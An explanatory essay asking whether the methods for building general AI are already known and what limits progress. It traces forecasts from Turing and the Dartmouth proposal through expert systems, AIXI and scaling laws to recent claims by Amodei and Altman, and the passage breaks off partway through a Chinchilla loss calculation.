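# Is the technology of general AI already understood, and what is the real bottleneck in building it?

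## What the question is asking

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, most of the intellectual work people do. Several companies are openly trying to build one, and researchers disagree about what stands in their way. Some think the learning methods are already known and what remains is computers, data and engineering. Others think a basic part of how learning works is still undiscovered. A third group expects AI to gain the abilities but worries about its goals. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because "general AI", "understood" and "bottleneck" each have several meanings, so two people can accept the same facts and still give opposite answers.

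### Where to set the bar

The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines general AI by performance on "most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, uses nearly the same standard. (Language models drafted most of that study's text, and the researchers checked it.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, sets a higher standard, requiring a system to equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI systems with a well-educated adult and grades them from 0 to 100 percent on tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent.

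Whether general AI already exists can depend on how it is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines a claim that general AI has arrived, with the well-educated adult as the standard. The systems of 2025 fail that standard because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and they had serious deficits, including in long-term memory, despite their wide knowledge. Forecasts also vary widely with the definition. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues report, the median AI researcher gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

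### How developers make a current model

Today's leading models are neural networks: layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. Training changes the weights in small steps. In its plainest form the rule is

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the other way, by an amount that η controls. Most of what follows consists of different choices of what to put into L.

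In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives very large amounts of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss at each point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is about 0.7 if it gave that token a 50 percent chance and about 4.6 if it gave it 1 percent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers spend this much partly because of scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's error and its size, data and computing power.

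Pre-training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes how developers turn it into something that answers. They first train it on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as before. Then people rank alternative outputs, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This last step is reinforcement learning, in which training changes a system so that the results of its actions score higher. A shortcut called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from the rankings. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) treats pre-training, training on instruction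 examples and preference training as the pipeline that frontier models share.

Human rankings are noisy and expensive, and they are unnecessary for some tasks. A program can check whether a proof is valid or whether code passes its tests, and developers can use the result as the reward. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) cites the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which such rewards drew out sophisticated reasoning without any instruction examples. Models trained this way often write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing power per question.

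Finally, developers turn the model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a terminal, and adding software that lets it plan and act over many steps. They can also train the model to use these tools. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) fine-tuned an existing open model on 30,395 demonstrations of tool use that had passed automatic checks. It then returned the software environment to a saved decision point, had the model try different actions, and trained it to prefer the action whose outcome proved better when checked.

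This outline is public, but companies keep most details of their most advanced models as trade secrets. Anyone who calls the recipe "known" should therefore specify who knows it.

### Three ways to understand a technology

When people call a technology understood, they may mean that somebody has a method that works, that somebody has a theory of why it works that can predict what happens when the method changes, or that somebody can list the steps that remain.

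Steam engines show how far people can get with a recipe but no theory. The University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* dates the start of work on the steam engine to the mid-1600s and James Watt's contributions to the 1760s. Thermodynamics, the science of heat, found solid footing only after 1850, when steam locomotives had already been running for about half a century. A well-known saying, which Today in Science History attributes to Lawrence Joseph Henderson, perhaps in 1917, is that science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science. This is a little unfair to the engineers, since Watt studied steam and heat closely and engine builders measured the work their machines did per bushel of coal. But those measurements could not show how good an engine might become. That limit came from theory, through the Carnot cycle, the most efficient cycle that physical law allows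 a heat engine.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) draw the same comparison in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They say developers found today's training methods largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. Because they advocate for such a theory, their low estimate of its present state carries some weight. The network, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight at every step, but the outcome of training is hard to predict because so many parts interact.

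Parts of a theory exist. Developers can use mathematical rules to carry training settings over from a small model to a large one, and Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which are simple regularities that people found by measurement. Their list of open problems includes a theory that captures the structure of natural data and a formal definition of the "features" that networks learn. They expect solutions within about a decade.

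How much the gap matters depends on what one wants to build. A laboratory can improve a model by experiment as long as the experiments keep producing gains, but vouching for a model in advance is harder. *AI and World Models* (2026) sets a strict standard, under which a valid safety case (a reasoned argument that a device is acceptably safe) requires a theory of the device that tests have confirmed. A less strict standard could rely more on testing, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that general-purpose systems are used in settings where developers typically cannot anticipate every use, let alone test it.

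Testing is not enough, because success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in the next. Much therefore depends on generalization, which means doing well in situations unlike those in training. An agent that has practised on one airline's booking page may have learned how booking works, or only where the buttons are. According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), the key question about pre-training for agents is whether a model learns stable abstractions or surface patterns that break when conditions change.

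Researchers can improve a recipe every year without knowing whether two steps remain or twenty. The blog post "AGI, ASI, A*I" collects undated remarks from leading researchers. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, thinks "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed"; John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks "it's hard to know what we need". These are second-hand fragments, but both men have worked with the recipe for years, and neither lists the steps that remain.

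### Capable, useful, safe

A capable system can perform a task, at least under test conditions. A useful system does work that somebody wants done, reliably and cheaply enough that they would hand the work over to it. A safe system is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malfunction or misuse.

A capable AI system can be surprisingly unhelpful in practice. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with the AI tools of the day but believed they were 20 percent faster. Those tools are obsolete, so the figure is no guide to current ones, but the trial shows that a high test score doesn't necessarily mean time saved. Practical benefits can also lag far behind a new capability. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after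 the first adoption, although software spreads much faster than wiring.

A useful system is not necessarily safe, since a system skilled at writing code is also skilled at writing malware. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, within the limits they set. It contributes to safety but is not the same thing, because a system that faithfully carries out a fraudster's instructions is aligned with its user and dangerous to everyone else. Getting human values into a machine's goals at all is a further difficulty, called the value-loading problem.

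### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage most delays the result, so that more of the other inputs helps little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three stages must follow one another: four years to build a capable system, three to make it reliable enough to use, and three to establish that it is safe. The total is ten years. Now somebody finds a way to do the capability work ten times faster:

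4/10 + 3 + 3 = 6.4 years

Making the longest stage ten times faster has cut the total wait by only about a third. Even if that stage took no time, six years would remain. Doubling the speed of all three stages, a much less striking achievement, would cut the total to five years.

The breakthrough cuts the wait for a capable system from four years to about five months, but a safe system still takes more than six years. For someone who wants a safe system, capability is no longer the bottleneck. The phrase "the real bottleneck" therefore has no meaning until the speaker says which kind of system they want.

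Real projects are less tidy than this. If the three stages could run at the same time, the wait would be four years at the start and three years after the breakthrough. One input can also replace another. A better algorithm may reach the same result with fewer chips, and a chip shortage would then cause less delay than it seemed to. Much of the dispute over general AI is about which stages must wait for others and which inputs can replace others.

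### Three positions and five points of dispute

On the resources view, the methods for building general AI are known, and what remains is to add computing power and data and refine the methods. On the missing-piece view, a basic part of learning is still undiscovered, and more resources will not make up for the gap. On the goals view, the hard part is giving a capable system the right goals and values.

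Sarma and colleagues call the question that divides the resources view from the missing-piece view arguably the central disagreement in forecasting general AI. Those two views compete directly, because both concern the capable system. The goals view is mainly about the safe one, and a person can hold it together with either of the others. The three part on five points:

- how much of past progress came from scale, and how much from new ideas;
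- whether current systems learn and generalize as people do;
- whether a system can be useful before its goals are right;
- whether good values come with better learning or need separate work;
- whether more resources, or AI systems that do the research themselves, will close whatever gap remains.

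## Who has said the principles were known, from 1950 to now

Since 1950, researchers have repeatedly claimed to know in principle how to build general AI and what remained to be done. They have named programs, search methods, stored knowledge and faster computers as the missing ingredient. Most gave reasons and some gave dates, so readers can check their claims against later events.

### Programs for machines that already existed

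In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. He thought the problem of building such a machine was "mainly one of programming".

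Turing reasoned from the storage capacity of the brain. Estimates ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end and supposed that most of it held visual memories, so that 10^9 digits would be enough for the game, at least against a blind opponent. A store of 10^7 was already practicable, and existing machines were probably fast enough. He then worked out the labour. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce

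60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

This is about the size Turing needed, provided nobody threw any of it away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind and then teaching it. Rewards and punishments could do part of the teaching, but each one carries very little information, so the program would also need instructions in some language. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine.

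By the mid-1990s an ordinary personal computer could store the 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) that Turing had estimated a machine would need for the imitation game, but nobody had the program. Developers now train language models, much as Turing proposed teaching a machine, instead of writing them out, but the models are far larger than he expected. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights. At 16 binary digits each, they fill 2.8 × 10^12 binary digits, nearly three thousand times his estimate for the game, though still within his range for the brain.

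McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues made the same diagnosis as Turing five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955). They allowed that existing computers might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". The major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of the machines. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and thought that ten people working for two months one summer might make a significant advance on language, abstraction, problem-solving or self-improvement.

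The proposal also touched on a difficulty that later became serious. A machine that can check whether an answer is right can in principle solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order, but McCarthy and colleagues noted that this is inefficient. To rule it out, they would need a theory of how efficient a calculation is, which they had only in part. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than they had thought. Muehlhauser (2016) reports the remark in a study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

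Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, made a bolder claim in 1957. He said that machines that could think, learn and create already existed, and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The chess forecast mattered because many early researchers believed that playing chess well relied on the general principles of intelligence, which they could isolate in chess and then apply elsewhere. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, forty years after the forecast. It relied on special hardware and very fast search, and it could only play chess.

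Simon's best-known forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". It comes from a 1960 essay, though writers often date it to his 1965 book, and Muehlhauser shows that the context changes its meaning. Simon was applying the doctrine of comparative advantage, in which each worker or machine does the tasks it is relatively best at, even if another is better at everything. He expected people to keep jobs that involve rough terrain, face-to-face service and some kinds of open-ended problem-solving. He was badly wrong about what machines would be capable of by 1980, but much closer about where they would be useful. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks the essay's predictions about work hold up remarkably well.

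Marvin Minsky, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, made two claims in *Computation* (Minsky, 1967). He predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, and he wrote in the preface that there is no reason to suppose machines have limitations that people do not share. The prediction failed, but that does not count against the second claim, which concerns what is possible and sets no date. By 1982 Minsky was calling the AI problem one of the hardest science had ever undertaken, according to American Heritage (2001).

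Some of their colleagues doubted the timetable from the start. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth proposers, argued in 1961 that a computer can imitate the brain only if somebody can describe the brain in detail, and nobody could. He suspected that tasks such as recognising patterns would need a new type of computer, in which large groups of components carried out each function together, and that it might be very hard to invent. This is an early form of the missing-piece view, and his description fits modern neural networks fairly well. But he expected few spectacular results from simulated nerve nets in the next decade or two.

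### Search, knowledge and hardware

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon stated the confidence of this period as a hypothesis, that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into structures, and changes those structures. They meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be a symbol system, and that any large enough symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. The system would solve problems by search, generating possible solutions and changing them step by step until one worked.

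The mathematician James Lighthill had already set out the main objection, in a 1973 report for the British research council that funded AI. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the problem, which people call combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead ten moves, counting both sides, means examining

35^10 ≈ 2.8 × 10^15 sequences

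A computer a thousand times faster would search only about two moves further. Programs that worked on small demonstrations therefore failed on larger problems, and no likely improvement in hardware would make them work. According to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government relied on the report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

Newell and Simon knew about the combinatorial explosion, and their answer was the heuristic, a rule of thumb for which possibilities the program should try first. But good heuristics usually came from people who already understood the particular problem, and a program equipped for one problem was little help with the next. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, from about 1990, Minsky similarly complained that the symbolic tradition's models were far too rigid and specialised to work outside the domains people had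 designed them for.

The physical symbol system hypothesis has survived in a weaker form. If a "symbol" can be any string of 0s and 1s, the hypothesis means only that a digital machine could be intelligent, and neural networks count as symbol systems too. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* reports that David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau think anyone who is not a dualist or a mystic must accept this version. But it gives no guidance on how to build an intelligent machine.

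If heuristics depend on knowledge of the subject, perhaps machines lacked that knowledge. Companies in the 1980s built expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. A system called R1, which checked and completed customers' computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Expert systems were useful but not general, and Muehlhauser concludes that the decade's excitement was mostly about such commercial products.

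*On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum first published in 1987, made the more ambitious argument that intelligent behaviour comes mainly from knowing a great deal. They thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked everyday knowledge. Lenat had begun the Cyc project in 1984 to enter this knowledge by hand, and they hoped that in the 1990s Cyc would have enough of it to understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading. Cyc grew to millions of hand-entered statements and found some commercial uses, but it never reached the point of learning mainly by reading. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that broad knowledge is important, but language models have since shown that a machine can get it from text without anyone entering it first.

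The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that the main shortage was computing power. In 1998 he estimated how many instructions per second a computer needs to match the retina, multiplied by the size of the brain relative to the retina, and got about 10^14 for the whole brain. From the trend in computer speeds, he expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s. Supercomputers passed it in about 2005, and single graphics chips did so well before 2020. Faster hardware did not by itself produce general AI, because the supercomputers of 2005 had no suitable program to run. But Moravec recognized how much computing power was needed, which Turing and the Dartmouth group had not. In 1961 Minsky still thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, and a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

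### AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power

In 2000 Marcus Hutter gave the purest form of the claim that only resources are missing. He mathematically defined AIXI, an agent that would need no further ideas if it had unlimited computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory and its limits. Its co-authors include Hutter and Shane Legg, who worked with him on the measure of intelligence that goes with AIXI, so the paper is partly the inventors' view of their own work.

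At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its environment is unknown, so it treats every environment that a program could simulate as a hypothesis, initially giving more weight to those with shorter programs. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation best. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan, averaged over the weighted hypotheses, and takes the first action of the best plan.

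Suppose there are only two hypotheses, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits. AIXI gives them starting weights of 2^−3 and 2^−5, so the simpler one starts with four times the weight of the other. If the longer program predicts each observation with certainty and the shorter one gives it a 50 percent chance, each observation halves that ratio. The weights are equal after two observations, and after five the longer program has eight times the weight of the shorter one.

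In 2007 Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) its intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments, and μ is one of them, including its rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Σ means adding the results for every environment in E. A chess program scores very low because it does well in one environment and badly in almost all the others. AIXI has the highest possible score.

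Nobody can run AIXI or calculate a score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Programs can approximate AIXI, and they improve with more computing power. A 2011 approximation learned small games such as noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man. But according to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to make steady gains in intelligence. Lighthill's objection therefore applies here too. No more ideas would be necessary with infinite resources, but a finite machine needs shortcuts that AIXI does not supply.

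Genewein and colleagues suggest that pre-training may be one such shortcut, producing a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor to which developers would then add planning. They see this as some support for the idea that current methods can be taken a long way, but call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They note that today's models remain weak at continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning, and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Unlike the steam engineers, Hutter had a theory of the ideal agent but no practical way to build one.

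AIXI also leaves open what goals an agent should have. The theory takes the reward as given by the environment, so the agent would pursue a harmful reward as skilfully as a good one. The original version also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is itself uncomputable. It could not, for example, foresee the consequences of damaging the computer it runs on. A 2025 extension of the theory tries to fix this.

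### What experts have expected

Famous forecasts come from a small and unusual group. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual predictions of human-level AI and found that about 70 percent came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, or a series of interviews by one person in 2011 and 2012. Surveys cover a wider range of opinion.

The earliest survey he found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27 percent expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later still. Simon's and Minsky's timetable was thus a minority view among their colleagues. In 2023, a year after the 50 years ran out, GPT-4 was still far below the adult level on the demanding scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. By that standard, more than half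 of the respondents were too optimistic. The survey did not record how confident they were, so we cannot tell how surprised they should have been.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts yet to check its forecasters against. The surveys do show that forecasts change. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which the research group AI Impacts organised, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey held one year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. Rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the 13-year change. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power give earlier dates, with central estimates in the 2030s.

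None of these questions is about what is missing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) came closer in a survey for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield general AI. This is the best-known evidence that most researchers reject the resources view, but the wording makes it hard to interpret. Someone who expects general AI from present methods plus several years of refinement could reasonably have chosen either side, depending on whether they counted refinement as "scaling up". The survey also predates the systems of late 2025 and 2026.

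The AAAI result is compatible with the move towards earlier dates. A researcher who believes that scaling alone will fail can still expect general AI soon if she thinks the missing ideas will come quickly. In 1977, McCarthy also thought that new ideas were needed. He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, but he was much less sure of the date and guessed that it would take between five and five hundred years.

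### Who gains from each view

Many claims about the bottleneck come from people with a stake in the answer. Gautam Mukunda writes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, in The Korea Times, that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to make about $760 billion in capital investments in 2026. Companies can justify such spending more easily, and AI laboratories can more easily raise money for computing, if computing power is the bottleneck.

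A new company has the opposite interest, because it cannot outspend these firms and needs investors to believe that an important idea is still missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who once championed scale and now says the field needs new ideas, started a company that raised $1 billion in 2024. University researchers without large computers also do better if ideas matter more than chips. Safety groups depend on donors who believe that alignment is unsolved and urgent. Muehlhauser wrote his history to inform Open Philanthropy's work on the risks of advanced AI. One of his findings, that people commonly exaggerate how extravagant the early forecasts were, is convenient for an organisation that wants the public to take AI forecasts seriously.

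There is direct evidence that money and persuasion have influenced what researchers said. Robin Gandy said his friend Turing meant the 1950 paper more as "propaganda" than as a deep contribution to philosophy. The encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop* mentions early doubts about whether anyone would fund such a visionary project. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who led MIT's AI laboratory, recalled that when funding was scarce, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

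An incentive makes a statement weaker evidence, but it does not make the statement false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think there is a 40 percent chance that known methods are enough. The head of a laboratory then tells you that they are. If she would have said so in any case, you have learned nothing and should stay at 40 percent. If she would say it with 90 percent probability when it is true and 60 percent when it is false, your estimate should become

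(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 50 percent

You can learn less from her because she has a stake in the matter, but that is no reason to go below 40 percent without evidence about the methods themselves.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In 1984, when investors were putting a lot of money into expert systems, Minsky and Roger Schank told *Fortune* that these systems relied on twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances would require new breakthroughs. The same year, a panel of AI researchers warned their own field that inflated expectations might end in disaster. The term "AI winter" comes from that panel.

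Spending one's own money is better evidence than asking for someone else's, and Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as a real signal because investors lose money if they are wrong. But investors can be sincere and mistaken. Mukunda recalls Samuel Langley, who in 1903 had $50,000 from the American government for his flying machine and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. The machine fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and understood that a pilot must constantly correct an aircraft's balance.

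### Whether past failures count against today's claim

The record of optimism about AI since 1950 is slightly better than critics of today's optimists often say. They say that people have made the same claim all along and have always been wrong, but some of those claims may never have been made. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and others interviewed for the article also accused the reporter of inventing quotations.

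Still, there are plenty of real failures, and they should count for something. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of success after n failures and no successes:

1 / (n + 2)

If we count six failed claims from Turing to Lenat and Feigenbaum, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next claim a one in eight chance of being right. But the six were not really independent, because Minsky also signed the Dartmouth proposal and Simon also made a claim with Newell. Counting each of these pairs as one leaves four failures and a chance of one in six. Both numbers are rough, but neither is close to zero. The rule also ignores what changed between attempts. Every attempt before a technology first works is a failure, even one made shortly before. Langley's machine crashed for the second time on 8 December 1903, and the Wrights flew nine days later.

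The earlier claims failed partly because Turing's programmers, the designers of expert systems and Lenat's team all depended on people writing down what the machine should know or do. Training has largely removed that obstacle. The early researchers also underestimated how much computing power they would need, in some cases by a factor of millions, and today's laboratories have far more of it.

Success on simple problems may also still mislead people about how close they are to general AI. Danny Hillis, who joined MIT's AI laboratory in the 1970s, remembered that powerful new methods "didn't seem to work" on larger and more complicated problems. In 1982 *Fortune* described the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and conclude that they are already on the way to a machine with real intelligence. Neural networks have scaled better than the old programs, since larger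 ones have predictably made smaller errors. But a model that does well on a test may still fail in the more varied conditions of real work, and we cannot tell from the record of the 1960s whether it will.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was one critic who looked at causes. In a 1965 report for RAND he criticised the AI methods of the day in detail, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument applied only to a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. Neural networks also run on digital computers, and his arguments about hand-written rules do not necessarily apply to them.

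## The case that known methods need only resources and refinement

People who now say that the principles of general AI are known think a large neural network will learn the necessary abilities by itself, given enough computing power, broad enough data and a suitable goal to optimize. They disagree about how much invention is still needed, and one of the people they cite most often no longer seems to share their view.

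### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in February 2026 he restated the hypothesis in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. It holds that a few basic inputs matter a great deal, while clever techniques matter very little. Speaking from memory, he thought he had listed seven of these inputs.

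Three of the factors are the amount of raw computing power, the amount of data, and the length of training. Another is the quality of the data, above all its breadth. Amodei's evidence for breadth comes from OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 learned from a fairly small body of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did little to improve its predictions of other writing. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on a wide collection of web pages, and the model began to generalize. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, a rough form of linear regression that nobody had taught it.

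The fifth input is an objective that can "scale to the moon", meaning the model can keep learning from it however good the model gets. Predicting the next token is such an objective, and so is reaching a goal through reinforcement learning (RL), whether a program checks the result or people judge it. The last two inputs, normalization and conditioning, keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range so that a long training run does not break down.

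The list names kinds of ingredients but doesn't specify which ones to use. Amodei says he meant it to cover robotics and game-playing systems as well as language models, so a laboratory that fully accepted it in 2017 would still have had to discover that predicting web text was the objective to pursue.

More recently, he has claimed that RL now scales just as pre-training did. Other companies have reported that a model's score on mathematics contests rises in proportion to the logarithm of its training time, and he says Anthropic sees the same on a wide variety of tasks. Developers started with contest mathematics, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He expects this broader training to lead to generalization, as it did for GPT-2. He gave no figures for Anthropic's curves, so outsiders cannot check them.

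Amodei sees a 90 percent chance that within ten years there will be "a country of geniuses in a data center," a far higher bar than OpenAI's economic one. He attributes about half of the remaining doubt to outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to tasks that are hard to verify, like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He grants that models need far more text than people do, but guesses that this probably doesn't matter.

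### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Amodei regards his hypothesis as basically the same as the better-known one in Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and a rival method based on search or learning overtakes theirs as computers get cheaper. This happened in chess in 1997 and in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

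These are real cases, but Sutton picked them, and he did not count the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. In his vision example, he also concedes that the winning networks still had convolution built in. Convolution, which applies the same small filter at every point of an image, is an idea about images that a person had to think of.

The essay is also a weaker endorsement of present methods than its popularity among their supporters suggests. Sutton wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that let a system find things out for itself, and someone could agree with him but still believe that nobody has found the right meta-method yet. Sutton may believe this himself. Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, told Amodei that Sutton is unimpressed by language models. Patel paraphrased Sutton as arguing that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions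 of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice tasks to learn to use Excel, though he was not sure Sutton would accept the paraphrase.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen does endorse this view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 response to OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but was 117 times larger, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. According to what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

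Gwern's explanation is that neural networks learn the easiest way to predict their data. A network trained on a few hundred sums can memorize them. Memorizing every sum on the internet would take an enormous table, so at some point learning to add becomes simpler. More data and harder data therefore push the network from memorizing towards learning rules. He offered this as a suggestion and said that researchers were still debating why large networks generalize at all.

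He contrasted it with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind. It holds that researchers still have to find the right algorithms one module at a time, but that each module will scale once found. Hassabis's remark that one or two big innovations may be needed is close to this view. Computing power matters as much under the weak hypothesis as under the strong one, but researchers still lack some of the necessary algorithms.

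Gwern made further predictions in 2022 in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* and later graded them himself. He expected continual learning to appear naturally when large models train online. He later noted that research still strongly supports this but that it is "not used in practice yet". He also expected the largest vision models to resist images designed to fool them. In 2025 he marked this "not yet proven" and added that researchers had dropped the question, partly because they turned to smaller models. He acknowledges that his worst miss was about business. He had thought the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly.

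### What Sam Altman said OpenAI knew

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the view most boldly in *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, where he wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI's traditional standard, as TIME noted, is the economic one, so Altman was not claiming to know how to match people at everything.

The post does not say what the method is. It says there is "still so much we don't know", though that remark covers the whole subject and not just building AGI. Its one forecast that people could check within the year is that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Because the forecast is only that this might happen, most outcomes would be consistent with it.

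Two weeks later, amid rumours that OpenAI had already achieved general AI, Altman told his followers to lower their expectations a hundredfold (Fortune, 2025). He was denying that OpenAI had built general AI, not withdrawing his claim to know how to build it, though some took the remark as a retreat. He later worried about energy, which is natural if he thinks the method is settled. The notes to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* list his reasons for calling energy the binding constraint on making chips.

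### How error falls with size and data

The best evidence for the resources view is quantitative. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average loss per token on new text, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

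Take a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the size of the model called Chinchilla that came out of this research:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Now make both the model and the data ten times larger. The second term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the third by 10^0.28, or about 1.9:

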